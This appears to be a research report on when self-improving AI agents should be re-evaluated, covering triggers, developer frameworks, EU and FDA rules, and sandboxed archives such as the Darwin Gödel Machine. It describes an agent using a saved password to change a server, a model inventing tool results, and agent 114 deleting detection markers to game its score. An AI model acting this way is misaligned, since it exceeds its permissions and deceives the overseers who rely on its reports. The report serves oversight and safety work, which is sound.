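Monitoring mostly shows what an agent does, so testers need a full evaluation, with long attempts, good tools and expert judges, to learn what it could do. Such an evaluation is too expensive to run every time an agent saves a note. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires the operator to test the system again. Fixing it in advance matters because an operator with customers waiting has a reason to decide that nothing important has changed. Most triggers in use today apply to a new or retrained model, and few would apply to an agent that improves while its model stays the same.

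### Four kinds of trigger

An operator can run a new evaluation at fixed intervals, after a certain amount of computing power has been spent on training, when the score on a small test jumps, or when the agent itself changes. The hypothetical coding agent from the first section can help compare these triggers. Within four weeks, it was using a saved password and an unapproved routine to change a shared server.

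On a six-month schedule, the operator would have discovered the routine about five months after the agent began using it. Scheduled tests don't require anyone to guess what might cause a change, so they can detect the effects of odd users, new data or a slow build-up of notes. But an operator can keep to the schedule and still avoid bad results by making large changes just after each test or by testing a clean copy with an empty memory. Frequent tests also tend to be hasty. Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best. It then extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush.

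Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers often use it because a developer can calculate it before training ends and there is little room to dispute the result. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Even for new models, such thresholds are becoming less useful. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article from 机器之心, reports that according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released this year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. These include models that advanced the state of the art. The comparison is rough because California's law also counts later fine-tuning, but a threshold meant to identify the strongest models could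 now miss some of them.

A trigger based on training compute does not work for an agent with fixed weights. Suppose an operator must test again whenever training compute reaches four times its level at the last test. An agent that only saves notes and scripts adds no training compute, so the ratio stays at 1 and the test is never triggered. SE-Agent's success at fixing bugs rose from 46% to 60% with no added training compute. Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it compute for longer before it answers.

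Some companies have tried to fix the measure by using "effective compute", which counts gains in training efficiency as extra computing power. If a developer doubles both its compute and its training efficiency, effective compute rises fourfold. In principle, one could also convert an agent's saved skills into effective compute. But the conversion would have to be based on the agent's test results, so the trigger would depend on a test score rather than on compute.

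A product that retrains its weights does use training compute, but in small portions. Suppose each of Composer's five-hour cycles used 1% as much compute as the original training. A fourfold trigger would never fire if the operator compared each version only with the one before it, but it would fire after 300 cycles, or about two months, if the operator compared each version with the last one that had a full evaluation. Every kind of trigger needs this comparison with the last fully evaluated version, because otherwise small changes can add up unnoticed.

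The third option is an indicator test, a small test that the operator runs often and must follow with a full evaluation if the score passes a set level. It responds to better performance from any source, including memory. It worked quickly at OpenAI this August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a few days of internal tests on the then unreleased model Astra showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded from these results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day.

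An indicator test measures only the skills its designers thought to include. The coding agent could have scored the same on a hacking test in week four as in week one, because it had acquired a password and a habit but had learned no hacking. An operator could also keep the agent's score under the set level without lying, by giving the agent less time, leaving out its saved tools, or choosing a test that measures the dangerous skill poorly. Frequent checks bring false alarms, and an operator who raises the level to avoid them will be slower to detect real growth.

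A trigger tied to agent state would have fired in the third week, when the agent put the server's password into its script. It is the only one of the four kinds that can fire before the agent uses its new access. The operator's system can enforce it by calculating a fingerprint, a short code that depends on every character in a file, for each script and instruction in the tested version. If a fingerprint changes, the system blocks the file from running until someone has checked it.

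It is hard to decide which changes should trigger an evaluation. A busy agent may save dozens of items a day, nearly all harmless, and if each one requires a full evaluation, the agent is no longer useful. If only new tools count, the agent can gain the same ability without an evaluation by extending an old tool, as the coding agent did. A trigger based on new permissions does not work for an agent that may run any command on its machine, because it already has permission for nearly everything it could learn to do there. State triggers also miss changes outside the agent, such as an online service that adds a way to delete customer records.

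The four kinds of trigger miss different changes, so it makes sense to combine them. An ordinary saved change could trigger a quick automatic test. A full evaluation would follow if the agent gained a password, access to a live system, new weights or a new base model, or if its score on the quick test had risen too far since the last full evaluation. A full evaluation would also be due by a set deadline, to catch changes the other conditions missed.

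### How long can an operator wait?

The deadline can be calculated if capability grows at a steady rate. Let *c* be the agent's capability on the day of a test, on a scale where ratios mean something, such as the length of the tasks it can complete. If capability doubles every *D* months, it will be *c* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* months. Suppose the danger begins at *m* times the present level, where *m* is the safety margin. The agent reaches that point when 2^(*t*/*D*) = *m*, so the next test must come within

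*t* = *D* × log₂(*m*)

For example, suppose an agent can complete one-hour tasks, and its operator believes that its safeguards are adequate up to 90-minute tasks. The margin is 1.5. If capability doubles every four months, the operator can wait at most 4 × log₂(1.5) = 2.3 months before a new evaluation.

Liu and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents complete half the time doubles about every seven months as new models are released, and they give this growth as one reason for frequent re-evaluation. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis of METR's updated data, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The table shows the longest wait, in months, for different margins.

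| Capability doubles every | Margin of 1.5 | Margin of 2 | Margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.1 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 months | 2.3 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 3.6 months | 2.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

At the fastest of these rates, a six-month schedule is safe only with a margin of at least 3.2.

The operator has to subtract the time needed to run the test and act on it from the wait. If an evaluation takes three weeks and stronger safeguards take another two, the operator in the example has to start about five weeks after the last test instead of ten. The 2.3-month wait also shrinks as the agent improves. If the operator tests after one month, the agent will be completing 71-minute tasks, the margin will have shrunk to 1.26, and 1.3 months will remain. Passing the test doesn't add to that time. To gain more, the operator has to improve the safeguards so that the danger begins at a higher level of capability.

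The rule works only if the operator knows both the agent's present capability and the point at which danger begins. Estimates of present capability can be far off. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, one model's time horizon rose from 40 minutes to about four hours when testers allowed it more tokens. An operator who had relied on the lower figure with a margin of 1.5 would have had no margin from the start. The point at which danger begins is no easier to measure. Anthropic's first safety policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the danger, but the company later acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. It dropped the figure from the next version because the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about how large a buffer to require.

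A steady growth rate is another assumption, and recent evidence counts against it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text before later stages of training, and found that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. AP (2026) reported an independent monitoring group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. If a doubling time of four months fell to two, the wait in the example would fall from 2.3 months to 1.2, and an operator who still used last year's rate would test too late.

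All of these rates describe growth across successive models, not within one agent that learns on the job. None of the experiments on learning agents has produced a doubling time for a dangerous ability, so any value of *D* that an operator puts into the formula comes from growth across models. That value probably overstates growth for an agent that keeps notes on one narrow job, and it may understate growth for one that installs skills from a public registry.

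The rule fails when capability jumps suddenly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If jumps larger than the margin occur at random, once a year on average, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%, however often the agent is tested. With tests every 2.3 months, the agent would run for an average of about five weeks between a jump and the next test. Weekly tests would cut this to three or four days, but the agent would still exceed the margin before it was tested.

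Many jumps in an agent's ability have a visible cause, such as a new base model, a password or a skill that somebody else wrote. The operator can hold back such a change until the agent has passed a test with it, which gives protection that scheduled tests cannot. An agent may also gain an ability without a visible cause, for example by discovering that three scripts it has had for months do something new together. The operator then has to rely on the indicator test and scheduled tests to catch the change.

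### What developers have promised

Developers of the most capable models set out their triggers in safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one. The early frameworks based their triggers on growth in effective compute, but there was little agreement on how large the increase should be. OpenAI's first version, in 2023, called for new tests after every twofold increase, Anthropic used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind in 2024 aimed for a sixfold one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added a time limit to cover improvements made after training.

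Anthropic has since dropped the compute figure. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose newest version took effect on July 8, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must publish an extra analysis in between if it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The same applies if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models do. Anthropic has 30 days to publish from the day it reaches this judgment, so a slow judgment also delays the analysis.

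A customer's agent could spend six months building a library of tools on an unchanged Claude model without triggering either event. The regular report might still discuss the risk, because it covers every publicly released model and has to describe how Anthropic monitors them. But no change in the customer's agent would make that report due sooner.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to a trigger based on agent state. It applies to new frontier models, to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. It also applies when a significant change in how people can use an existing model makes earlier findings out of date, for example if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model or adds a major feature. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and experts investigate further if a model crosses a test's indicator threshold.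 In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU, and described the older one as still the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI would therefore have to review its findings if it gave every user's agent a permanent memory, but not if one agent then filled that memory with something dangerous. The framework counts adding the feature as a change, but a self-evolving agent changes as the contents of its memory change, even though the feature stays the same.

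The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses "early warning evaluations." Each has an alert threshold, set low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Testers try to give the model the kinds of tools and supporting software that people are likely to build around it. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. This approach applies the interval rule, but without published values for the margin or the growth rate. A later version of a model needs a new risk assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

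The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the broadest list of triggers. Independent experts drew up the Code in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life at trigger points they define themselves. The Code suggests basing these on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the compute a model uses to answer, or its "affordances", meaning the tools and access it has. Signatories must update their safety report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because of further training, access to additional tools, or a material change in how other software uses the model. They must also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions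 such as a model that has not changed.

This covers all four kinds of trigger on paper, but the duties fall on the company that provides the model, which often cannot see what another company's agent has saved. The company that runs the coding agent could see the script with the password, but it has not signed up to these duties.

### A threshold crossed on a forecast

One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to its whole research effort, a system of people and AI agents that builds the next generation of models and keeps gaining capabilities. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute rises ninefold,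 and at double the pace it would rise 81-fold.

Even insiders found it hard to tell whether this had happened. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of the analysis (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), and no measurement of research progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that they had not.

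On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. An earlier version of the filing acknowledged that Anthropic had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. A trigger that waits for benchmark trends responds to research that is already finished. A forecast can give earlier warning, but outsiders cannot easily check it. According to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing some material, including forecasts for future models.

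The case also shows that the effect of a trigger depends heavily on who interprets it. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic also revised the definition of the threshold in July to make clear that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. It had a substantive reason, since the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway acceleration. In November, the company declared the threshold met when it could have kept arguing that its current models fell short, so there is no sign that it used its discretion to avoid the trigger. But a company under more pressure could use the same discretion to avoid one.

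### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a common measure, based on perplexity, for deciding when developers should stop and check their safeguards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each word that comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, the error that developers reduce during pretraining, the first stage of training.

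Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on November 30 for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up.

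Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a company finds a better way to train with the same hardware. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure. Loss also seems to track capability at least some of the time. Anthropic's unreleased November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on a combined measure of capability.

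Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published those figures on December 4 together with his objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit on loss would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, because a developer that reached the limit could stop pretraining, spend the rest of its budget on the later stage, and produce a far stronger model with the same measured loss.

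Kaplan's third objection is that the measure is easy to game. If the test text were computer code, a developer could leave some code out of pretraining and teach programming by reinforcement learning afterward. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI currently measures loss on its own code while Anthropic uses other data and units, so Kaplan thinks only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A shared limit would need a shared test that every company kept out of its training data.

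These objections concern new models, but the problem is worse for an agent that learns after release. Saved notes and scripts don't change the base model's loss, so perplexity shares the main weakness of training compute. Cursor does change Composer's weights, but it uses rewards, and loss doesn't capture that kind of training. An operator could try measuring how well an agent predicts its own project's files with its memory loaded, but the score would improve just as much if the agent had memorized the names of harmless files as if it had learned where the passwords were. A limit on perplexity might still help companies decide when to pause before building a stronger base model, but the operator of a learning agent would need a different measure.

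Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other figures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Oversight is relevant to learning agents because it could get worse while every measure of capability stayed the same. If an agent began making twice as many changes each month with the same number of reviewers, its operator would have reason to evaluate it again even if it had become no more capable.

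### How the law treats products that keep learning

Lawmakers had to deal with changing products, mainly software that retrains on new data, before open-ended agents were in use. Both the EU and the US let the maker describe changes in advance, and changes that stay within the description need no new approval.

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's safety requirements, before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the Act explicitly exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, along with the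 methods that keep the system compliant.

A hypothetical program ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act, and learns each week from recruiters' choices. Its provider could document that the weight given to experience may change, that accuracy must stay above a stated level, and that the gap between the selection rates of men and women must stay below a set limit. Weekly updates within these bounds would need no new assessment. The program would need one if it found a hobby that predicted recruiters' choices and the gap exceeded its limit, or if an employer began using it to choose whom to dismiss.

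Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to the high-risk uses it lists from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. The separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

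The coding agent would probably fall outside both sets of rules. It isn't a high-risk system unless the company uses it for one of the listed purposes, and the company that runs it did not make the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. An agent that gains capabilities by saving scripts uses no training compute, so those gains would not set off this rule or any other compute trigger.

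In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on AI software in December 2024. The plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests each new version must pass, and how updates reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without submitting a new application.

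Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to release versions retrained on images from new scanner models, provided each one finds at least 92% of the bleeds in a fresh set of 1,000 scans. If the company wants the software to detect tumors as well, it needs a new application, because changes in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA advises makers to limit the number of changes and choose ones they can test.

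US medical device rules also guard against gradual drift. A company can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed later under the plan. Otherwise, changes could accumulate from one device to the next. An operator follows the same principle by comparing every version of an agent with the last fully evaluated one.

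### Can anyone approve changes that nobody can foresee?

Both legal schemes assume that the maker can say in advance what will change. By definition, an open-ended system keeps producing artifacts that get harder to predict from what the observer knew on the day of approval. A plan that lists specific changes would soon stop covering what the system produces, because its most valuable products are ones that nobody anticipated.

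A plan based on performance fails for a similar reason. A regulator could approve an agent only while it can't complete tasks that take two hours or more. But its designers want it to improve, and if they succeed, it will eventually exceed that limit. At best, such a plan would work as a trigger for re-evaluation, backed by a legal penalty.

An operator can still approve a range of changes for an open-ended system if the range limits what an artifact can affect. The composer of chess problems from the second section could surprise people forever while producing only chess problems. For the coding agent, an operator could approve every future script that runs on a disposable copy of the database with no passwords and no network connection. The operator would not need to predict the scripts, because software outside the agent could enforce those conditions whatever the scripts contained. A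 new evaluation would be due before the agent, or someone acting for it, used a script on a live system.

The FDA's second component suggests going further and approving a procedure instead of a list. The operator would commit in advance to how it will test each new artifact and what result would keep the artifact out of use. This works as long as the tests fit the artifact. A test of whether a script changes only the intended table is little help in judging a script that opens a connection to another company's server, and a truly new artifact may have no suitable test yet. The plan should therefore keep an artifact out of use if no test covers it, even if it passes all the existing tests.

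Any such range has to apply to everything the agent has saved as a whole, because items that are each within the range can together fall outside it. The limits also delay useful improvements. For example, an agent confined to a copy of the database can invent a better way to repair the live one, but it cannot use that method until someone has tested it.

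## Can new abilities be held in a sandboxed archive until they are checked?

With a sandboxed archive, a system learns inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where code can run without affecting anything outside. For example, an agent can try anything it invents on a disposable copy of a database, and if an invention goes badly, its operator only has to make a fresh copy. The system stores each new version of itself in an archive, along with the version's lineage, the record of which earlier versions it came from and what changed at each step. Customers keep using an older version until someone has checked a newer one and promoted it to live use.

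Suppose the coding agent from the first section had spent its four weeks in such an archive. Without the archive, testers who saw only the week-four agent would have to work out what its notes, scripts and routine could do together. With it, they could compare the third week's version with the second week's and find that a script now reaches a shared server and contains the server's password. They could then reject the third week's version and let the agent continue from the second week's. Testers could check each change separately instead of running one large test at the end, and after a failure they would discard only one branch of the work instead of the whole system.

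Small tests of individual skills still need to be supplemented by an occasional larger test, because skills that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The tests also need to cover safety, but those used in the best-documented archive of this kind check only whether the code works.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine fills its archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for practical software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests. It also keeps a growing population of agents, an idea taken from Darwinian evolution.

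The archive begins with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In the main experiment, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The model's weights never change, so all of the system's gains come from changes to the code around the model.

Each round begins with a draw that decides which agents will be parents. The draw depends on test scores and numbers of children, without any model to judge which agents are interesting. If an agent solves a share *a* of its test tasks and already has *n* children that can edit code, its weight in the draw is

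*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The formula favors agents that score well and agents that have had few children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them (0.047). Once the better agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to become parents. The system excludes agents with a perfect score, but every other agent has some chance of being chosen.

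A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, such as a better way to edit files. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, creating a new agent, its child. o1 also sees the benchmark's private tests, which could help an agent cheat by writing the answers into its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of such cheating.

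Testing happens in stages to save money. Every child attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.

A new agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, however low its score. About half of the new agents (51.3%) could edit code, and the system discarded the others.

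After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. The archive accounts for much of this gain. The best score was 23% when the researchers kept only the latest working agent, and 39.7% when they kept the archive but always chose the top scorer as parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

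### What the entry test leaves out

The entry test doesn't check whether an agent still refuses to write malware, stays within its permissions or reports its results honestly. Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' performance and code changes and found no harmful or malicious behavior. They never used the agents in real development environments, so no version in their archive was promoted.

One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements was to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best. In Shao and colleagues' tests, AFlow found a very similar workflow, which eliminated most of the model's refusals. If the Darwin Gödel Machine lost refusals in the same way, its entry test would not detect the loss.

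An unsafe agent that could edit code would therefore stay in the archive. Every archived agent with less than a perfect score can become a parent, so its fault could appear in new agents at any later time. An operator could prevent this by setting the agent's chance of being selected as a parent to zero and keeping it only for inspection. Open-ended search evidently gains from keeping agents that score badly, but these experiments don't show what it would lose by excluding agents that fail a safety test. The loss could be large if useful abilities often develop from unsafe versions.

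A check on a stored agent also goes out of date when the operator changes its underlying model. With its code unchanged, the best agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks when it ran on the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19% for the first agent on the same model. Upgrading the base model may give every agent in the archive new abilities at once, none of which the earlier tests covered.

### The agent that removed the markers

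The clearest failure in the Darwin Gödel Machine came from an attempt to make it more honest. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running the command. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent later took its code to have passed.

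Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault over 150 rounds. Each new agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second if it also used real tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

The researchers detected invented tool use with special markers, which the agent's code wrote into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model faking a tool call would imitate the log and copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. The researchers hid the checking program from the agents while the agents modified themselves, and told them not to change the markers.

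Agent 96 reached 1.67, the second-highest score, without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use, which made fake calls easier to detect. Later versions tried several fixes, such as deleting an invented result from the model's text when no tool had run. These changes reduced the fault but did not eliminate it.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but the model could still invent results. The agent had stopped writing the markers that the checking program looked for and recorded the same tool calls in a different format.

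The researchers could see how agent 114 had earned its score because the lineage record contained the exact lines that the agent had deleted. Sakana AI says the record let them catch the cheat quickly, but somebody still had to read it. A comment in the code described the edit as a switch to a structured format, which a hurried reviewer could have mistaken for tidying. A perfect score after two modifications is an obvious reason to look closely. An agent that cheated and scored 1.5 might have escaped attention, and under the usual rule for choosing parents, its high score would have made it more likely to have children.

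Zhang and colleagues found, though they give no figures, that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking functions. Agent 114 could still defeat the checking program without seeing it, because the program relied on markers in code that the agent could edit. It is unclear whether the agent had worked out what the markers were for. In a safer design, the sandbox would record every tool call in a place the agent could not reach. The agent could then rewrite its own logging without affecting that record.

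### Agents that change how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can rewrite how they solve tasks, but they cannot change the procedure that proposes their improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Meta with the same lead author, removes that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that can rewrite the whole program, including the rewriting part.

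Hyperagents can change their prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and calls to the model, and how they plan further changes. They cannot change the tests, the task data, the base model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues keep these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming their evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

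In a separate experiment, the researchers let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents too. The average score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for choosing parents at random and 0.53 for the researchers' own rule, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Giving the agents control of that rule had no measurable benefit in this test, which is a good reason to leave it fixed.

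Hyperagents also became better at improving themselves, an ability that an ordinary test would miss. In 100 rounds, they had learned to predict which papers a conference would accept and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. They then scored zero on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Over the next 50 rounds, the part that rewrites the program produced new versions, the best of which typically matched an expert's grade for 63% of the solutions. A fresh hyperagent given the same 50 rounds typically stayed at zero.

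Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that rewrites the program. The result was 62% when the researchers transferred only that part, compared with 10%, with wide variation between runs, when they transferred only the part that solves tasks. The rewriting part had earlier created a memory for its conclusions and a program for tracking scores, without being told to. Zhang and colleagues think these general tools explain why it could improve so quickly at a new job.

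The starting score of zero exaggerates the improvement, because a fresh agent fails by not answering in the required format. The advantage also shrinks with time. In 200-round runs where the rewriting part could also change, fresh hyperagents reached 61% and transferred ones 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Still, a tester who examined the transferred agents on the first day would have found no ability to grade mathematics. It is therefore worth testing what an entry in an archive of self-improving agents can become, as well as what it can do now. An operator could adapt the researchers' method by copying an entry, letting the copy improve at a worrying skill for 50 rounds, and recording its best result. This test would need stronger isolation than ordinary learning because it would deliberately try to create the dangerous ability.

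Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit or understand them, and that sandboxes and controlled tests may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced only 80 agents in two weeks, or fewer than six a day, so one person could have read every change. If a system made 1,000 changes a day and each took 15 minutes to read, reviewing a day's changes would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour days.

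### What to check before promotion

An operator who cannot read every change can focus on the versions that are candidates for live use. If one version in a hundred is a candidate, 1,000 changes a day produce ten candidates. But each candidate contains every change since its last fully checked ancestor. If each has 20 such changes and no two candidates share any, reviewers still have to read 200 changes a day, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes per change.

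Chen and colleagues propose a promotion gate that first removes every candidate that fails a requirement on its sources, permissions, privacy, budget or reversibility, then ranks the rest by usefulness. The order matters. If a gate simply added up points, a new database routine that gained 40 for speed and lost 10 for using a live password would have 30 points and might well win. If the gate first removed every candidate with a live password, the routine would be excluded.

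Chen and colleagues also propose that the gate run the current agent and the candidate on the same fixed tests. If the candidate does its job just as well but has become less safe, the operator should narrow its scope, isolate it or send it to a person for review.

The gate also has to check new skills against those already in use. ChainGuard, one of the defenses in their survey, traces how a new skill could exchange data with an agent's existing skills, and blocks the installation if it finds the new skill would complete a harmful chain. It cannot address files that the existing skills produced before the check.

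Evidence that promotion gates work is still limited. In one experiment, attackers added false records to the experience from which an agent wrote its skills. A gate that required support from more than one group of sources blocked all 25 candidate skills that came from a single group. The experiment assumed that the records were already grouped correctly, and coordinated attackers could imitate independent sources.

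### Recalling a fault that has spread

Some faults will pass every check, and the operator will then need to recall the agents that carry them. If every agent in an archive adds one child per round, and each child inherits its parent's code, the number of agents with a given fault doubles each round. A fault that starts in one agent would be in 2⁵ = 32 agents if someone found it after five rounds, and in 1,024 if it went unnoticed for ten.

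The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive grows more slowly, because each round adds at most a few agents. If one agent in an archive of ten is faulty, and every agent is equally likely to be the next parent, the faulty share stays at a tenth on average as the archive grows. An archive of 40 agents would contain about four faulty ones, although chance could make it one or ten. A fault that raises an agent's score would spread faster, because an agent that cheats to raise its score from 20% to 50% becomes about ten times as likely to be a parent.

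A complete family tree shows which agents descend from the faulty one, but an agent can also pick up a fault from a version that is not its ancestor. When a hyperagent rewrites itself, it can read the whole archive, so it may copy an idea from a distant branch. To trace such a fault, the operator would need a record of each agent's parent and of what the agent read before it made a change.

Deleting all 32 agents would be simple, but it would destroy anything useful they had learned since the fault appeared. Chen and colleagues advise operators to isolate suspect items and save their lineage before deleting anything, because a hasty repair can erase the evidence of what went wrong. To keep the useful changes, an operator could return to the last clean ancestor, reapply the later changes one at a time, and test each result.

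*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a similar method for an agent's memory. The method starts from a memory that someone has identified as faulty and traces the claims, plans and actions that may have depended on it. It keeps those with independent support and reruns the affected steps that matter to the answer. It cannot undo irreversible effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

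Even a single recent change can be hard to undo. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, it cannot restore the old limit unless it recorded it first. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 600 tasks that each called for a change to an agent's software and a procedure for undoing it. They tested each change and its undo procedure in many simulated setups, some quite different from the original. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 (41%) were not reliably undone in these tests.

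Ordinary rounds of feedback and correction repaired none of the 197 failures. In 143 of them, the model lacked the undo commands it needed, for example to restore files, close network connections or put processing steps back in order. With a richer set of commands, it repaired 142 of these. Another 48 were repairable with the original commands, and the model repaired 38 of them after the researchers gave it a detailed account of what its undo procedure had left wrong.

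These results are encouraging for developers who plan for reversal from the start. However, Sah and colleagues undid each change immediately, so they did not test whether an undo procedure still works after other changes have built on the first one, as in an archive with 32 faulty agents.

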